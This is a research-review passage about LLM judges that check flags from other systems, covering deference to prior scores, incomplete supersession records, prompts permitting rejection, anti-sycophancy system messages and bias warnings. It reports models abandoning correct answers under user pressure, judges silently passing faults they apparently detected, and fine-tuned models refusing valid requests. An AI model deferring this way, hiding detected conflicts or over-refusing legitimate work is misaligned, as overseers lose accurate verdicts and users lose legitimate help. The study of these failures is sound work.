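With the neutral prompt, the judge gives the summary about 3.4 when the previous score is 1.0 and about 4.2 when it is 3.9. With the warning, it gives between 4.03 and 4.05 for every previous score. The value of the previous score no longer affects the warned judge, but it still scores the summary almost half a point lower when it sees a previous score than when it sees none.

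This may happen because any score below the pass mark in the metadata also shows that the answer has already failed at least once. A judge may ignore the number and still expect flaws in a text that somebody sent back. This explanation is a guess, since Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test a version with an irrelevant number in the same place.

An ordinary flag has no number, unless the detector adds a severity or confidence score. Without a number, almost all of the effect would be the part that the warning did not remove here. The results from the labelled messages are more encouraging, because the warning helped there even though a label has no number either.

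The warning also raised the summary's score by a quarter of a point when there was no metadata to disregard, so it had made the judge more lenient in general. A developer who compared the two prompts only on runs where the judge saw previous scores would see the average rise from 3.82 to 4.04, just over the pass mark, and might wrongly conclude that the judge had become less deferential.

### A record with half its entries missing

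Systems that answer questions from a collection of documents sometimes cite a document that a newer one has replaced. A developer can add a judge to catch this and give the judge a record of which documents replaced which. Such records tend to have gaps, and a replaced document with no entry will look current.

Shah and colleagues built a test of this from 48 cases in which one RFC, a numbered document that specifies how the internet works, replaced another. Each faulty answer cited an RFC that was already out of date on the day in question. They paired it with three correct answers: one cited the newer RFC, one cited the old RFC as of a date before its replacement, and one cited an RFC that a newer one had updated but not replaced. A judge that objects to every old document would wrongly reject the second, and a judge that objects whenever a similar newer document exists would wrongly reject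 the third.

The judge read the titles, dates and abstracts of the older and newer RFCs. The researchers had removed sentences announcing that the newer RFC replaced the older one, so the judge usually had to infer this. They counted a catch only when the judge gave the replacement as its reason for objecting.

With a complete record, all four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, as a simple lookup would. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the entries at random. For the 24 affected faults, the record now listed a replaced document as "in force". They presented this damaged record in four ways:

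- as the result of an "amendment record lookup", with the status "in force";
- as the same lookup, with the status "no replacement recorded";
- with the status "in force", under a heading that called it an unverified note from an automated tagger;
- as the original lookup, with a warning that the record was incomplete and a document listed as in force might have a replacement.

The table gives the number of faults caught out of the 24.

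| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | Warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did much worse with the damaged record than with no record. In 75 of the 77 misses under the plain "in force" line, the judge passed the answer without comment, although Gemini often reported a conflict once the researchers gave it a code for doing so. A second random deletion produced similar losses in all four judges, but half of its items were also in the first.

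The neutral rewording hardly helped, even though "no replacement recorded" is true. The judges seem to have taken the absence of an entry as evidence that no replacement existed. A developer therefore cannot fix the problem just by wording the record more modestly.

The other two presentations brought Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude most or all of the way back to their performance without a record. The gains for Gemini and GPT-5.5 remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Claude's gain did not, though Claude recovered 7 of the 8 catches it had lost and added a new one. Gemma recovered at most 5 of the 13 catches it had lost.

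Shah and colleagues consider whether the record dominated simply because its line was short, explicit and close to the end of the prompt. The line was just as prominent in the two versions that worked, which counts against this explanation for the three responsive judges. More likely, these judges relied on the record because the prompt gave them no reason not to. That was defensible, and it changed when the prompt supplied a reason.

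Kapetanovic and colleagues had less success, which may be partly due to the kind of warning they used. They told the judge to ignore the earlier score without saying that it was wrong, whereas Shah and colleagues described a real weakness of the source. The evidence available to the judge may matter as much. A judge can use two dates and two similar abstracts to show that a record is wrong, but it cannot prove from a summary that a score of 3.0 was too low. The experiments also used different models, so comparing them cannot show which difference was responsible.

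### The false alarms that came back

The judges began catching errors again, but they also began making their earlier mistakes again. Of the answers, 48 cited an RFC that had been updated but was still valid. The table shows how many of these each judge wrongly rejected on the grounds that the RFC was out of date.

| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | Warning of gaps |
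|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The record correctly listed these RFCs as "in force" in every version. Shah and colleagues argue that a judge weighing the record against the texts would have had no reason to raise more false alarms after the warning. This slightly overstates the case, because the judge cannot know which entries are missing, so the warning rightly lowers its trust in every "in force" line.

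Still, the judge should have given the record some weight. If the record omits half of all replacements, it lists a replaced document as "in force" half the time and a current document as "in force" every time. An "in force" entry should therefore halve the odds that a document is out of date. If the judge thought replacement was 50% likely after reading the abstracts, the entry should lower that to 33%. On borderline cases, a judge with the record should raise fewer false alarms than a judge without it.

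The three responsive judges did not clearly behave this way. Together they raised 23 false alarms without a record, 23 with the unverified note and 21 with the warning. Their catches were also almost the same in the three conditions, at 63, 59 and 62 out of 72. They seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, with little sign of combining the two. The prompt may have made combining them difficult, since it described the record as omitting "some" replacements when it omitted half.

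Without the record, the judges relied heavily on how similar two documents looked. Every updated RFC that they wrongly rejected in that condition had nearly the same title as the newer one. They also missed more real replacements when the title had changed. Gemma caught 29 of 33 with similar titles but only 2 of 15 with different ones. In a collection where new versions look unlike old ones, such as contracts and their amendments, a warning might leave the judge with much less evidence to use.

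Some of the false alarms may not be mistakes. All four judges objected to an answer that cited the original specification of a routing protocol after a newer RFC had introduced version 1. The publisher's index lists the older document as still in force, but a reader asking which document specifies the protocol might well prefer the newer one.

Despite the false alarms, both presentations were worthwhile for the three responsive judges on this set of items. With the warning, GPT-5.5 made 14 more catches and raised 8 more false alarms, while Gemini made 21 more catches and raised 6 more false alarms. The balance could easily reverse in a real collection. If valid citations outnumbered outdated ones by a hundred to one, the same false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than catches.

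### From clearances to flags

In this experiment, documents that the judge should have rejected were cleared because entries were missing. A flag has the opposite effect, so warning the judge that a flag may be wrong should make it confirm fewer flags, and the resulting errors would probably be false rejections rather than false alarms. Some evidence suggests that the result will not carry over to flags unchanged.

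The other half of Shah and colleagues' damaged record still correctly flagged 24 faults by listing the cited RFC as replaced. Subtracting one set of published counts from the other gives the judges' results on these faults. Without any record, Gemini and Claude each caught 20 of the 24, GPT-5.5 caught 23 and Gemma caught 18. When the entries appeared as unverified notes, every judge caught all 24. The heading that made three judges stop trusting wrong clearances did not make any judge reject a correct flag, even for faults the judge missed without the record.

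This result suggests that a warning need not cause false rejections. But it may also mean that the judges accept accusations even when told the source may be wrong, in which case the same warning would do little against a wrong flag. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the record contained no wrong accusations.

Shahriar and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they softened the earlier verdict, which is not the same as warning that it may be wrong. In five of the six models that followed their blunt SAFE and VULNERABLE labels, saying instead that the code had passed or failed its checks reduced the effect of a clearance on detection from 11.1 percentage points to 4.1, while the effect of a flag stayed at 8.0 points. Both effects were measured against a neutral prompt.

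The two tests by Kapetanovic and colleagues also provide only limited evidence about flags. The scoring task is the one that resembles a flag, because the previous scores were always failing grades, and the warning did not reduce the shift there. The warning worked best in the group of 219 messages, but none of those messages was compliant. Each wrong label either marked a message as compliant or named the wrong violation, so the group never included a false flag on a harmless message. Both tests of the warning used only GPT-4.1.

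A judge also has less need of a warning when it can check the flag. Kimi K3, for instance, disputed 61% of Liu and Gao's specific false alarms without a warning, so there was little for one to correct.

A model may find an alert harder to reject when it is accurate but irrelevant. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), models wrote programs, then revised them in response to an analyser's alerts. On one benchmark, the analyser flagged a network connection that the task required. The prompt told the models to put the task first, but in 79 of 83 cases they followed the alert and removed the connection, which broke the program. The alert probably described the code correctly, so the models could not refute it by reading the code. A safety judge faces the same difficulty when someone asks innocently about poisons, because the classifier has correctly detected a mention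 of poison.

These models were writing code, which may make them more willing to comply than a judge would be. The instruction also ranked the task above the alert but did not include a warning that alerts could be wrong. That warning would have been accurate in another part of the study, where about half of the alerts on working programs were false alarms.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a small pilot study in which models saw falsified findings from an automated tool. When the prompt told them to verify the findings against the image, the study's measure of deference fell from 83.3% to 50.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 42.9% to 21.4% and from 20.0% to zero for two other models. None of these reductions was significant after correction for multiple tests. With the instruction, every explanation cited the image but none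 mentioned that it conflicted with the finding, so a judge's claim to have checked a flag is weak evidence that it did.

A warning may do less harm for the company with 200 flagged transcripts than it did with the RFCs. The record's lines differed from one document to the next, so a judge that stopped using them lost information about which answers were wrong. A bare flag is the same on every transcript, so a judge that ignored it would lose only the 30% starting point, which the company can put in the prompt.

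If the company adds a warning, the evidence suggests that it should accurately describe a particular weakness of the classifier, such as a tendency to flag any mention of a poison, rather than order the judge to disregard the flag. The company should also run the judge on a sample of transcripts without mentioning the flags. Three of Shah and colleagues' judges fell back on their own reading when warned. If the company's judge does the same, the violations it misses in the run without flags are roughly the ones whose flags it will wrongly reject once warned.

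## Does saying that rejection is a correct answer change verdicts?

Prompt writers add sentences saying that rejecting a flag can be a success, because a warning about the classifier does not tell the judge this. In one medical study, such sentences made older chat assistants much more likely to refuse requests based on a false claim. The evidence on judges is more limited. When judges were given an extra answer code, only one in four used it often. Two worked examples stopped another judge from objecting to correct answers.

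### Permission, valuation, default and answer slot

Prompt writers have at least four ways to make room for a rejection, and each works differently.

| Device | Example | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | "You may reject the flag." | Remove the impression that the judge has to confirm |
| Valuation | "Rejecting a wrong flag counts as a success." | Make a correct rejection worth as much as a correct confirmation |
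| Default | "If you are unsure, reject." | Settle the cases that the evidence leaves open |
| Answer slot | A third code, such as CANNOT CONFIRM | Let the judge report a doubt without giving either verdict |

GitHub permits the model to reject by telling it that finding no security issue is fine. The sentence suggested for the 200 transcripts gives rejection a value by stating that REJECT is worth as much as a correct CONFIRM. ProjectDiscovery makes rejection a strong default by instructing the model to treat every finding as a false positive until evidence shows otherwise.

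Telling the judge that it may reject a flag adds little when the prompt already lists CONFIRM and REJECT as the possible answers, since the list shows that both are allowed. It matters more when the rest of the prompt is written as if the flag is right, for example with the question "Which rule does the transcript break?"

Simple arithmetic shows how a valuation would affect an ideal judge. Let p be the probability that the flag is right, C the value of a correct CONFIRM and R the value of a correct REJECT, and suppose that wrong verdicts are worth nothing. The judge does best by confirming when

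> p × C > (1 − p) × R, or equivalently p > R / (C + R)

Telling a judge that a correct rejection is worth as much as a correct confirmation should raise its threshold for confirming a flag only if it had been giving rejections less value. If a correct rejection is worth a quarter as much as a correct confirmation, the judge should confirm any flag with more than a 20% chance of being right. If the two are worth the same, it should require more than 50%. Language models may not weigh verdicts this way, and equal values are the wrong setting for a company that fears missed violations more than false alarms.

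An instruction to reject when unsure raises the threshold for confirming a flag by design. Suppose the judge is sure about 150 of the 200 transcripts and unsure about the other 50, of which 15 are violations. If it had been confirming all 50, the instruction removes 35 false confirmations and adds 15 false rejections, but the judge is no better at telling the 15 violations from the other 35. The instruction also leaves "unsure" undefined, so two models may apply it to very different numbers of transcripts.

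Giving the judge a separate answer for unsure cases keeps them out of both CONFIRM and REJECT. This need not move the threshold between those two verdicts, but someone then has to examine the unsure cases. If the company's software drops them from the list instead, unsure cases are discarded by default.

### Letters about two names for one drug

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested permission to reject requests on assistants, using models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers asked the models for a persuasive letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and to take the generic version instead. Both names referred to the same drug, so the letter would have misled its readers. The models had the knowledge to notice this, because they had matched brand names to generic names almost perfectly in the researchers' earlier work.

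The researchers used 50 drugs, ranging from very common names to rarer ones, and four versions of the prompt:

- the plain request;
- the request with explicit permission to reject it;
- the request with a reminder to recall how the two names are related;
- the request with both additions.

With the plain request, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the letter every time. Permission alone raised rejections to 32 out of 50 for GPT-4 and 31 for GPT-4o, but hardly changed the number for the two Llama models. The reminder alone helped GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B the most. The table shows how many of the 50 requests each model rejected with both additions.

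| Model | Plain request | Permission and reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 47, with the right reason |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 47, with the right reason |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 33, without the right reason |

Permission to reject seems to have let GPT-4 and GPT-4o use knowledge they already had. A request for a letter doesn't offer "no" as an answer, so permission could make a large difference. A judge choosing between CONFIRM and REJECT already has that option, so the same sentence will probably help it less.

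Chen and colleagues' permission to reject also encouraged the model to check whether the request contained a logical flaw, so it was partly an instruction to look for a false premise. The experiment therefore cannot show how much "you may reject this" alone would have achieved. The reminder was more specific, since it pointed to the one fact that exposed the mistake. The researchers acknowledge that such reminders do not scale, because the prompt writer has to know in advance which fact each false request depends on.

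With both additions to the prompt, Llama 3 8B went from one unexplained rejection to 33, and it did not point out that the two names meant the same drug. It may have learned from the prompt that rejection was the expected answer. A rejection rate can therefore mislead if the judge returns only REJECT, because readers can't tell whether it understood the mistake or followed the hint.

Every request in this part of the study was false, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score. The researchers did test valid requests, but on versions of GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B that they had trained to reject false ones, using 300 examples of well-explained rejections. These two models rejected 100 and 99 out of 100 false requests about cancer drugs, even though the prompt didn't say they could reject them. But they complied with only 15 and 12 of 20 valid requests, which included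 real drug recalls.

Chen and colleagues regard this as a reasonable balance, since the models explained their refusals. For a judge, losing a quarter or more of the valid cases would be a serious problem. Giving permission in a prompt may lose fewer valid cases than training does, or more.

### Prompts that take permission away

A prompt can also discourage disagreement by accident. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) presents 300 false claims from 21 subject areas, each both alone and within up to ten routine tasks. Each task has a background, a required output and an instruction that discourages unsolicited comments. The study calls it "correction suppression" when a model corrects a claim presented alone but goes along with it in a task.

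The study reports that this is common. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the instruction against comments, because the background and the required output also change. Still, it suggests a problem for prompts that ask a judge to do something with a flag other than decide whether it is right. If the company told its judge to rate the severity of each violation from 1 to 5 and return only the number, the judge would have no way to report that a transcript was harmless. Adding "you may reject the flag" would contradict the output format, so the company would do better to change the format.

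Instructions about tone can change verdicts too. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, 2026) studied models that gave moral advice on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They compared each model's judgement when the user told the story with its judgement of the same story told neutrally in the third person. In their scoring, 0.5 means the user's perspective made no difference on average, and a higher score means the model shifted in the user's favour.

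The researchers then told two models to be more receptive by engaging thoughtfully with the user's view, while remaining free to disagree. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the models wrote their judgement first and only then reworded it, the scores stayed close to their original levels, at 0.48 and 0.50. A company that asks its judge to be considerate towards the staff who raised a flag might therefore unintentionally get more confirmations.

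### A code for records that conflict with the evidence

Shah and colleagues tested an answer option on their four judges, which checked whether answers cited outdated documents. In the main test, the judges had to choose a reason for each objection from a fixed list, such as that the document had been replaced or that the content was wrong. A reader pointed out that the list had no entry for a record that contradicts the documents. The judges that passed faulty answers without comment might have detected the contradiction but had no suitable way to report it.

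The researchers therefore added a code for cases where the record and the evidence disagree, or where the judge cannot confirm that the cited document is still current. They tested the code with the damaged record and no warning. The table covers the 24 faults where that record wrongly listed the cited document as in force.

| Judge | Used the new code | Caught, old list | Caught, with new code | Passed silently, old list | Passed silently, with new code |
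|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 1 | 0 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 15 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 9 | 13 | 13 | 10 |

The code made a large difference only for Gemini. In more than half of its silent passes, Gemini apparently could detect a conflict but did not report it. The other judges rarely or never used the code, so the lack of a suitable answer does not explain their silent passes.

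With the code available, Gemini reported a conflict on only one of the 144 correct answers. When the researchers had instead warned it that the record was incomplete, it caught 22 of the 24 faults but wrongly rejected six valid citations. Gemini found fewer faults with the code than with the warning, but it also raised fewer false alarms. This comparison is tentative because the researchers tested so few items and only one wording of the code.

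A report of a conflict is less useful than a catch because it doesn't establish that the answer is wrong, so someone would have to review the 14 reports. Shah and colleagues did not count these reports as catches, and by their measure Gemini caught nothing with the new code. The code also covered both contradiction and mere uncertainty, so it is unclear which Gemini meant.

The original list already included "other", but the judges had never used it to report a conflict on the faults they missed. A judge may need a code that describes its particular doubt. The new code also served as a hint that records can conflict with the evidence, which could be why Claude caught four more faults without ever using it. The researchers did not test that difference, though, and it may be chance.

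For flagged transcripts, a comparable code might be "the classifier's stated reason does not match the transcript". The judge could use it to record a specific disagreement, and the company could still decide whether such cases go to staff or come off the list.

### System messages that invite disagreement

Developers can also invite disagreement in general terms in the system message. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two such messages in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* The "reflective" message asks the model to avoid being "overly agreeable" and to consider whether a claim is correct before accepting it. The "assertive" message, which is longer and more forceful, tells the model to treat the user's claims "as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree", and not to change an answer merely because the user pushes back.

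Both messages permit disagreement and warn that the user may be wrong. Neither says that a correct disagreement is worth as much as a correct agreement, or gives a default for uncertain cases.

The researchers tested the messages on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. The user then supported a wrong answer or questioned the right one. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model gave up its correct answer.

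| Pressure from the user | Llama, no message | Llama, reflective | Llama, assertive | Qwen, no message | Qwen, reflective | Qwen, assertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a belief or doubt | 57.4 | 21.8 | 43.2 | 51.3 | 48.3 | 43.6 |
| Hopes for a certain answer | 57.7 | 4.3 | 19.0 | 73.6 | 41.8 | 35.0 |
| Objects after the answer | 84.7 | 25.1 | 46.7 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 35.7 |
| Objects and gives an argument | 89.7 | 79.2 | 89.5 | 72.1 | 70.1 | 75.0 |

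More forceful wording did not reliably work better. The milder message helped Llama more in all four rows, while Qwen did better with each message in two rows. A developer cannot tell from a message's wording which model it will suit.

Both messages almost stopped working when the user added an argument, even one with little substance. In one argument, the user claimed only that the question's wording ruled out the other choices, and in another that "the relevant principle" pointed to the user's answer. Flags often come with a reason too. Liu and Gao's judges resisted false alarms that made specific, checkable claims about the code. A judge can't check a reason that sounds plausible but refers to nothing in particular, and a general invitation to disagree may do little against it.

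The messages also changed answers when there was no user claim to dispute. On MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, the reflective message lowered Llama's accuracy from 57.0% to 35.9%, and the assertive one lowered Qwen's from 67.9% to 52.4%. Both models also did worse on a set of general-knowledge questions. Their results on several other tests hardly changed, and larger models may be less affected. But a developer who adds such a message to a judge's prompt should also check the judge's verdicts on items without a flag.

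Shapira and colleagues tried the same messages on four current models, two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family (Terra and Luna). This test included questions that the models had got wrong, paired with a claim that gave the right answer. The messages mention only the user, but they also made the models less likely to accept answers from sources described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook. The drop in acceptance of the user's answers was closely correlated with the drop for reliable sources (0.87). If a judge responds the same way, inviting it to doubt flags will make it reject some correct ones.

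Telling a model how often a source is right may guide it better than inviting it to disagree. The researchers told the models that a source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, then had the source support a wrong answer. The models followed the source more often when the stated accuracy was higher, though this doesn't show that they gave it the right weight. The result supports telling the judge of the 200 transcripts that 30% of the classifier's flags are right.

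### Telling the judge what counts as success

None of these experiments isolates the effect of telling an LLM judge that rejecting a wrong flag counts as a success. Isolating it would require giving a judge the same flags with and without that statement.

Another of Shapira and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing this, though it used assistants rather than judges. They told the four current models that only factual correctness would affect their score. In one version the user would see the answer, and in the other only an independent grader would. They also checked that the models understood the setup. The answers still shifted towards the user's wrong claim, by about the same amount in both versions.

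A statement that only correctness counts therefore does not remove deference. It may still reduce it, but the researchers did not test this by running the comparison without the statement. The result does weaken one reason to expect a large effect from telling a judge that rejection is correct. If the models had agreed mainly to please the user, private grading should have made them more independent. Shapira and colleagues argue instead that models treat a claim as evidence and give it too much weight. If so, telling them that disagreement is welcome does not change that weight.

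Praising only one verdict can strongly affect judges. A sentence in Shahriar and colleagues' prompt about the benefit of identifying safe code made models miss more vulnerabilities. That prompt contained no flag, but the result still suggests that prompts praising correct rejections should give equal attention to correct confirmations, unless the developer wants the judge to reject more.

A developer can also show the judge an example in which finding no error is the right verdict. In a pilot study, Shah and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 32B to judge 48 correct answers, each citing an old document for a date when it was still in force. The judge rejected 43 of them on the grounds that the document was out of date. It rejected only five after the researchers added two worked examples to the prompt, one of which showed a judge passing a correct answer.

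The judge caught 42 of 48 real faults before the examples were added, and the published scores imply that it caught about 43 afterwards, so it was not passing everything. The share of faults it caught minus the share of these correct answers it rejected rose from −2 percentage points to +79 with the examples, but only to +23 with an instruction to check first whether the document had been replaced.

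This result comes from a single model with no flag in its prompt, and the examples may have taught it to compare dates as well as showing that a pass was acceptable. Worked examples are still worth trying alongside a valuation. For the 200 transcripts, the company could show the judge one flag that was right and one that was wrong, each with the correct verdict and the reason for it. The wrong flag should be a typical false alarm, such as a flag on an innocent question about a poison, because the judge may learn from the example which mistake to look for.

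## Does naming the specific error help the judge avoid it?

Naming an error seems to help most when the judge can already identify the right answer but gives weight to something irrelevant, such as a fake citation. It helps less when avoiding the error takes work, such as finding an arithmetic mistake. It can also lead the judge to report errors that aren't there. In one experiment, a judge told to check for missing steps found fault with half of the arguments that contained no error.

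### Three levels of detail

A prompt can describe an error in general terms or in great detail.

| Level | Line of prompt | What the judge still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Call for objectivity | "Avoid bias and be as objective as possible." | Which biases matter here and how to notice them |
| Named bias with a definition | "Beware of deference, the tendency to confirm a flag because another system raised it." | What a wrong flag looks like |
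| Description of the mistake | "The classifier often flags users who quote a threat in order to report it. Check whose words they are." | Whether this transcript is such a case |

The prompt's author must read the classifier's false alarms to write the description. A list of known biases is enough to write the definition, and anyone can write the call for objectivity.

A judge can overcorrect in response to either warning. One that tries too hard not to defer will reject flags of every kind, whereas one that applies the warning about quoted threats too broadly will mostly excuse people who put a real threat in quotation marks.

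### Warnings about seven biases

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a first-level prompt with one that falls between the second and third levels. The standard prompt told the judge to avoid "any potential bias" and be as objective as possible. The warning prompt named one bias, defined it and explained how to resist it.

In most of the tests, the judge chose the correct one of two answers. The researchers used 500 items for each of seven biases:

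- position (favouring the answer that comes first);
- verbosity (favouring the longer answer);
- bandwagon (following a claim about what most people prefer);
- sentiment (favouring a positive tone);
- authority (favouring citations and scholarly language);
- confidence (favouring an assertive tone);
- formatting (favouring a professional layout).

They built the authority, confidence and formatting sets themselves by having Llama 3.3 70B rewrite both answers. In one authority item, the correct answer says nothing in particular happens to a phone left charging past 100%, while the wrong answer cites an invented 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." that supposedly documented phones dying.

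The table shows the percentage of correct choices, except for position, where it shows how often the judge made the same choice after the answers swapped places.

| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6, standard | Claude Opus 4.6, warning | gpt-oss-120b, standard | gpt-oss-120b, warning | Gemma 4 26B, standard | Gemma 4 26B, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 78.8 | 90.6 | 71.2 | 82.8 | 51.0 | 74.8 |
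| Confidence | 99.0 | 99.0 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 92.8 | 96.4 |
| Bandwagon | 95.4 | 96.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 95.8 |
| Sentiment | 86.4 | 90.8 | 86.2 | 86.0 | 78.9 | 81.2 |
| Position | 87.4 | 85.6 | 80.0 | 83.9 | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| Verbosity | 94.0 | 95.2 | 95.0 | 94.4 | 76.4 | 75.4 |
| Formatting | 97.6 | 96.8 | 95.2 | 94.6 | 91.2 | 90.8 |

The warning raised the score in 13 of the 21 comparisons, lowered it in seven and left it unchanged in one. The authority warning had by far the largest effect, raising Gemma's score by almost 24 points on a set where it had done no better than chance.

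The formatting warning lowered all three judges' scores, but only by two to four items out of 500. Differences that small may be noise, since Yin and colleagues report both 91.8% and 92.6% for what appears to be the same test of Claude on position.

Gemma's result on verbosity is harder to dismiss. The judge was wrong on almost a quarter of the items, so it had plenty of room to improve, but the warning didn't help. These items are maths problems, and knowing that a longer solution isn't necessarily right doesn't help a judge tell which solution contains the mistake. On the authority set, a judge probably knows that phones survive overcharging, so it only has to stop giving weight to the citation. This explanation is a guess, but it suggests that a warning only stops the judge from relying on a bad reason, and the judge still has to find a good one itself.

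The bandwagon set is the most similar to a flag, because the judge reads a claim about what others think. Warning the judges to ignore such claims helped all three, though only Gemma gained more than 1.5 points.

### A test that cannot show over-correction

In the authority, confidence and formatting sets, the embellished answer is always wrong, so a judge that always picked the plainer answer would score 100% without knowing anything about phones. The large gains on authority may therefore reflect better judgement, a new bias against citations, or both.

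With the standard prompt, Claude chose wrongly on 106 authority items. The warning corrected 62 of these, and the final score implies that it introduced three new errors. But the set contains no items where the well-referenced answer is true, so it can't show whether the warning makes judges wrongly reject such answers. Real references are evidence, yet the warning told judges to ignore "the presence or absence of references". To measure this effect, the researchers would have to add true answers with genuine citations.

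Only the position test could show this sort of over-correction. The warning told the judge to reconsider whether the second answer "might actually be better" if it was leaning towards the first by default. A judge that took this too far would favour the second answer and become less consistent. Claude's consistency fell by 1.8 points, possibly by chance, while that of the other two judges rose.

The warnings also did more than name a bias. The authority warning told judges not to penalise an answer for lacking citations or sounding unsure. The researchers had rewritten the correct answers to sound casual or hesitant, so the warning described both parts of the manipulation, the citations and the tone. The position and bandwagon warnings included rules about following the user's instruction that are not in the published standard prompt. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a detailed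 warning closely matched to the test, but not how much of the gain came from naming or defining the bias.

### Looking for the bias afterwards

Yin and colleagues also tried naming the bias after the judge had chosen. The same model read the question, the answers and its choice, reasoned step by step about whether the named bias had influenced it, and then chose again with this critique in view. The critique raised the score in 20 of the 21 comparisons. On verbosity, where the warning had failed, Gemma's score rose from 76.4% to 91.6%.

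On authority, the warning worked better than self-critique for all three judges. The warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 errors, and self-critique corrected 28. One question asked what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed, and Claude had picked the answer saying that the paper documented a link with vaccination. Claude wrote in its critique that the paper was fraudulent, but still reported no bias because that answer seemed more relevant to the question.

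The critique was about what had motivated the first choice, but a choice can be wrong without being biased. A developer who wants a second opinion on a flag should therefore ask whether the flag is right, not whether the detector was biased. The critique prompt also required the model to treat ambiguous cases as unbiased, which favoured the earlier verdict and may have preserved some errors.

The researchers tried two alternatives on Claude to find out whether the critique needs the name of the bias. The generic version asked about "any systematic bias", and the all-types version defined all seven biases without saying which one was relevant. The table shows the scores in percent.

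| Bias | Standard prompt | Named critique | Generic critique | All-types critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 78.8 | 84.4 | 80.8 | 84.4 |
| Verbosity | 94.0 | 98.6 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Position | 87.4 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 90.2 |
| Sentiment | 86.4 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| Bandwagon | 95.4 | 97.4 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Confidence | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Formatting | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.4 | 97.4 |

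Across the seven biases, a critique that named the bias produced an average gain of 3.1 points, compared with 1.8 for a generic critique. Yin and colleagues conclude that the generic critique is nearly as effective, which holds for position and sentiment, but on authority and verbosity it achieved much less than half of the named critique's gain. A critique that listed all the bias types matched the named one on authority and came close on verbosity, so a developer who doesn't know which bias to expect could list several.

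A named critique could help because it names the error or because it lets the judge reason in writing, which the ordinary prompt forbade. The generic critique also allowed written reasoning, but the named one did better on Claude's verbosity items, which suggests that reasoning alone was not enough there. The researchers did not test the generic critique on Gemma, so reasoning may account for more of Gemma's large gain.

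A model might also be more lenient towards a choice it recognises as its own. To test this, the researchers described the same earlier choice either as Claude's own or as another model's. The scores differed by at most 0.8 points on any bias. A company could therefore probably use one model for both stages without this problem, although the two calls may still miss the same errors.

### Quoted hate speech

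Describing a particular mistake worked well in another experiment, which also counted errors in the opposite direction. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied posts that argue against hate speech or misinformation in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. Such posts often repeat the claim they oppose. For example, someone who writes that it's inaccurate to call a vaccine an experimental gene therapy mentions the false claim without making it.

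The researchers first established that this confusion caused many of the mistakes. When GPT-4 failed to recognise that a post only mentioned harmful language, it called that post harmful 15.8% of the time in a separate test, compared with 4.5% when it did recognise this.

They then added an instruction that defined the distinction and said that mentioning hateful or false language doesn't make a text hateful or false. They also tested examples without the instruction, and a version that combined the instruction, examples and step-by-step reasoning.

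| GPT-4's prompt | Counterspeech called hateful | Hate speech caught | Corrections called misinformation | Misinformation caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.9% | 80.0% | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| Instruction | 5.4% | 79–80% | 7.3% | 89.6% |
| Examples | 5.0% | 79–80% | 5.3% | 86.1% |
| Full version | 1.6% | 77.6% | 4.2% | 89.6% |

The full version removed more than four-fifths of the wrong accusations of hate speech and lowered detection by only 2.4 points. The instruction alone was less impressive. For misinformation, it reduced wrong accusations by 2.9 points and detection by 2.4, nearly an even trade. The hate-speech results also have wide margins of error, up to five points either way on the plain prompt's 8.9%.

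This experiment used GPT-4, an old model, and didn't give it a flag to review. But the mistake closely resembles that of a classifier that flags every mention of a poison. Gligorić and colleagues warn that their approach could let harmful posts through if writers disguise them as counterspeech. A judge told to excuse quoted threats has the same weakness, because people who learn of the exemption may disguise their threats as quotations.

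### A critic with two errors to look for

The email study by Dunivin and colleagues is the closest test of a named failure mode on actual flags. The critic's prompt names two errors. One is mistaking a debate about a criterion for an assessment of the project, which is a form of the same confusion between using and mentioning. The other is misreading the theme's definition.

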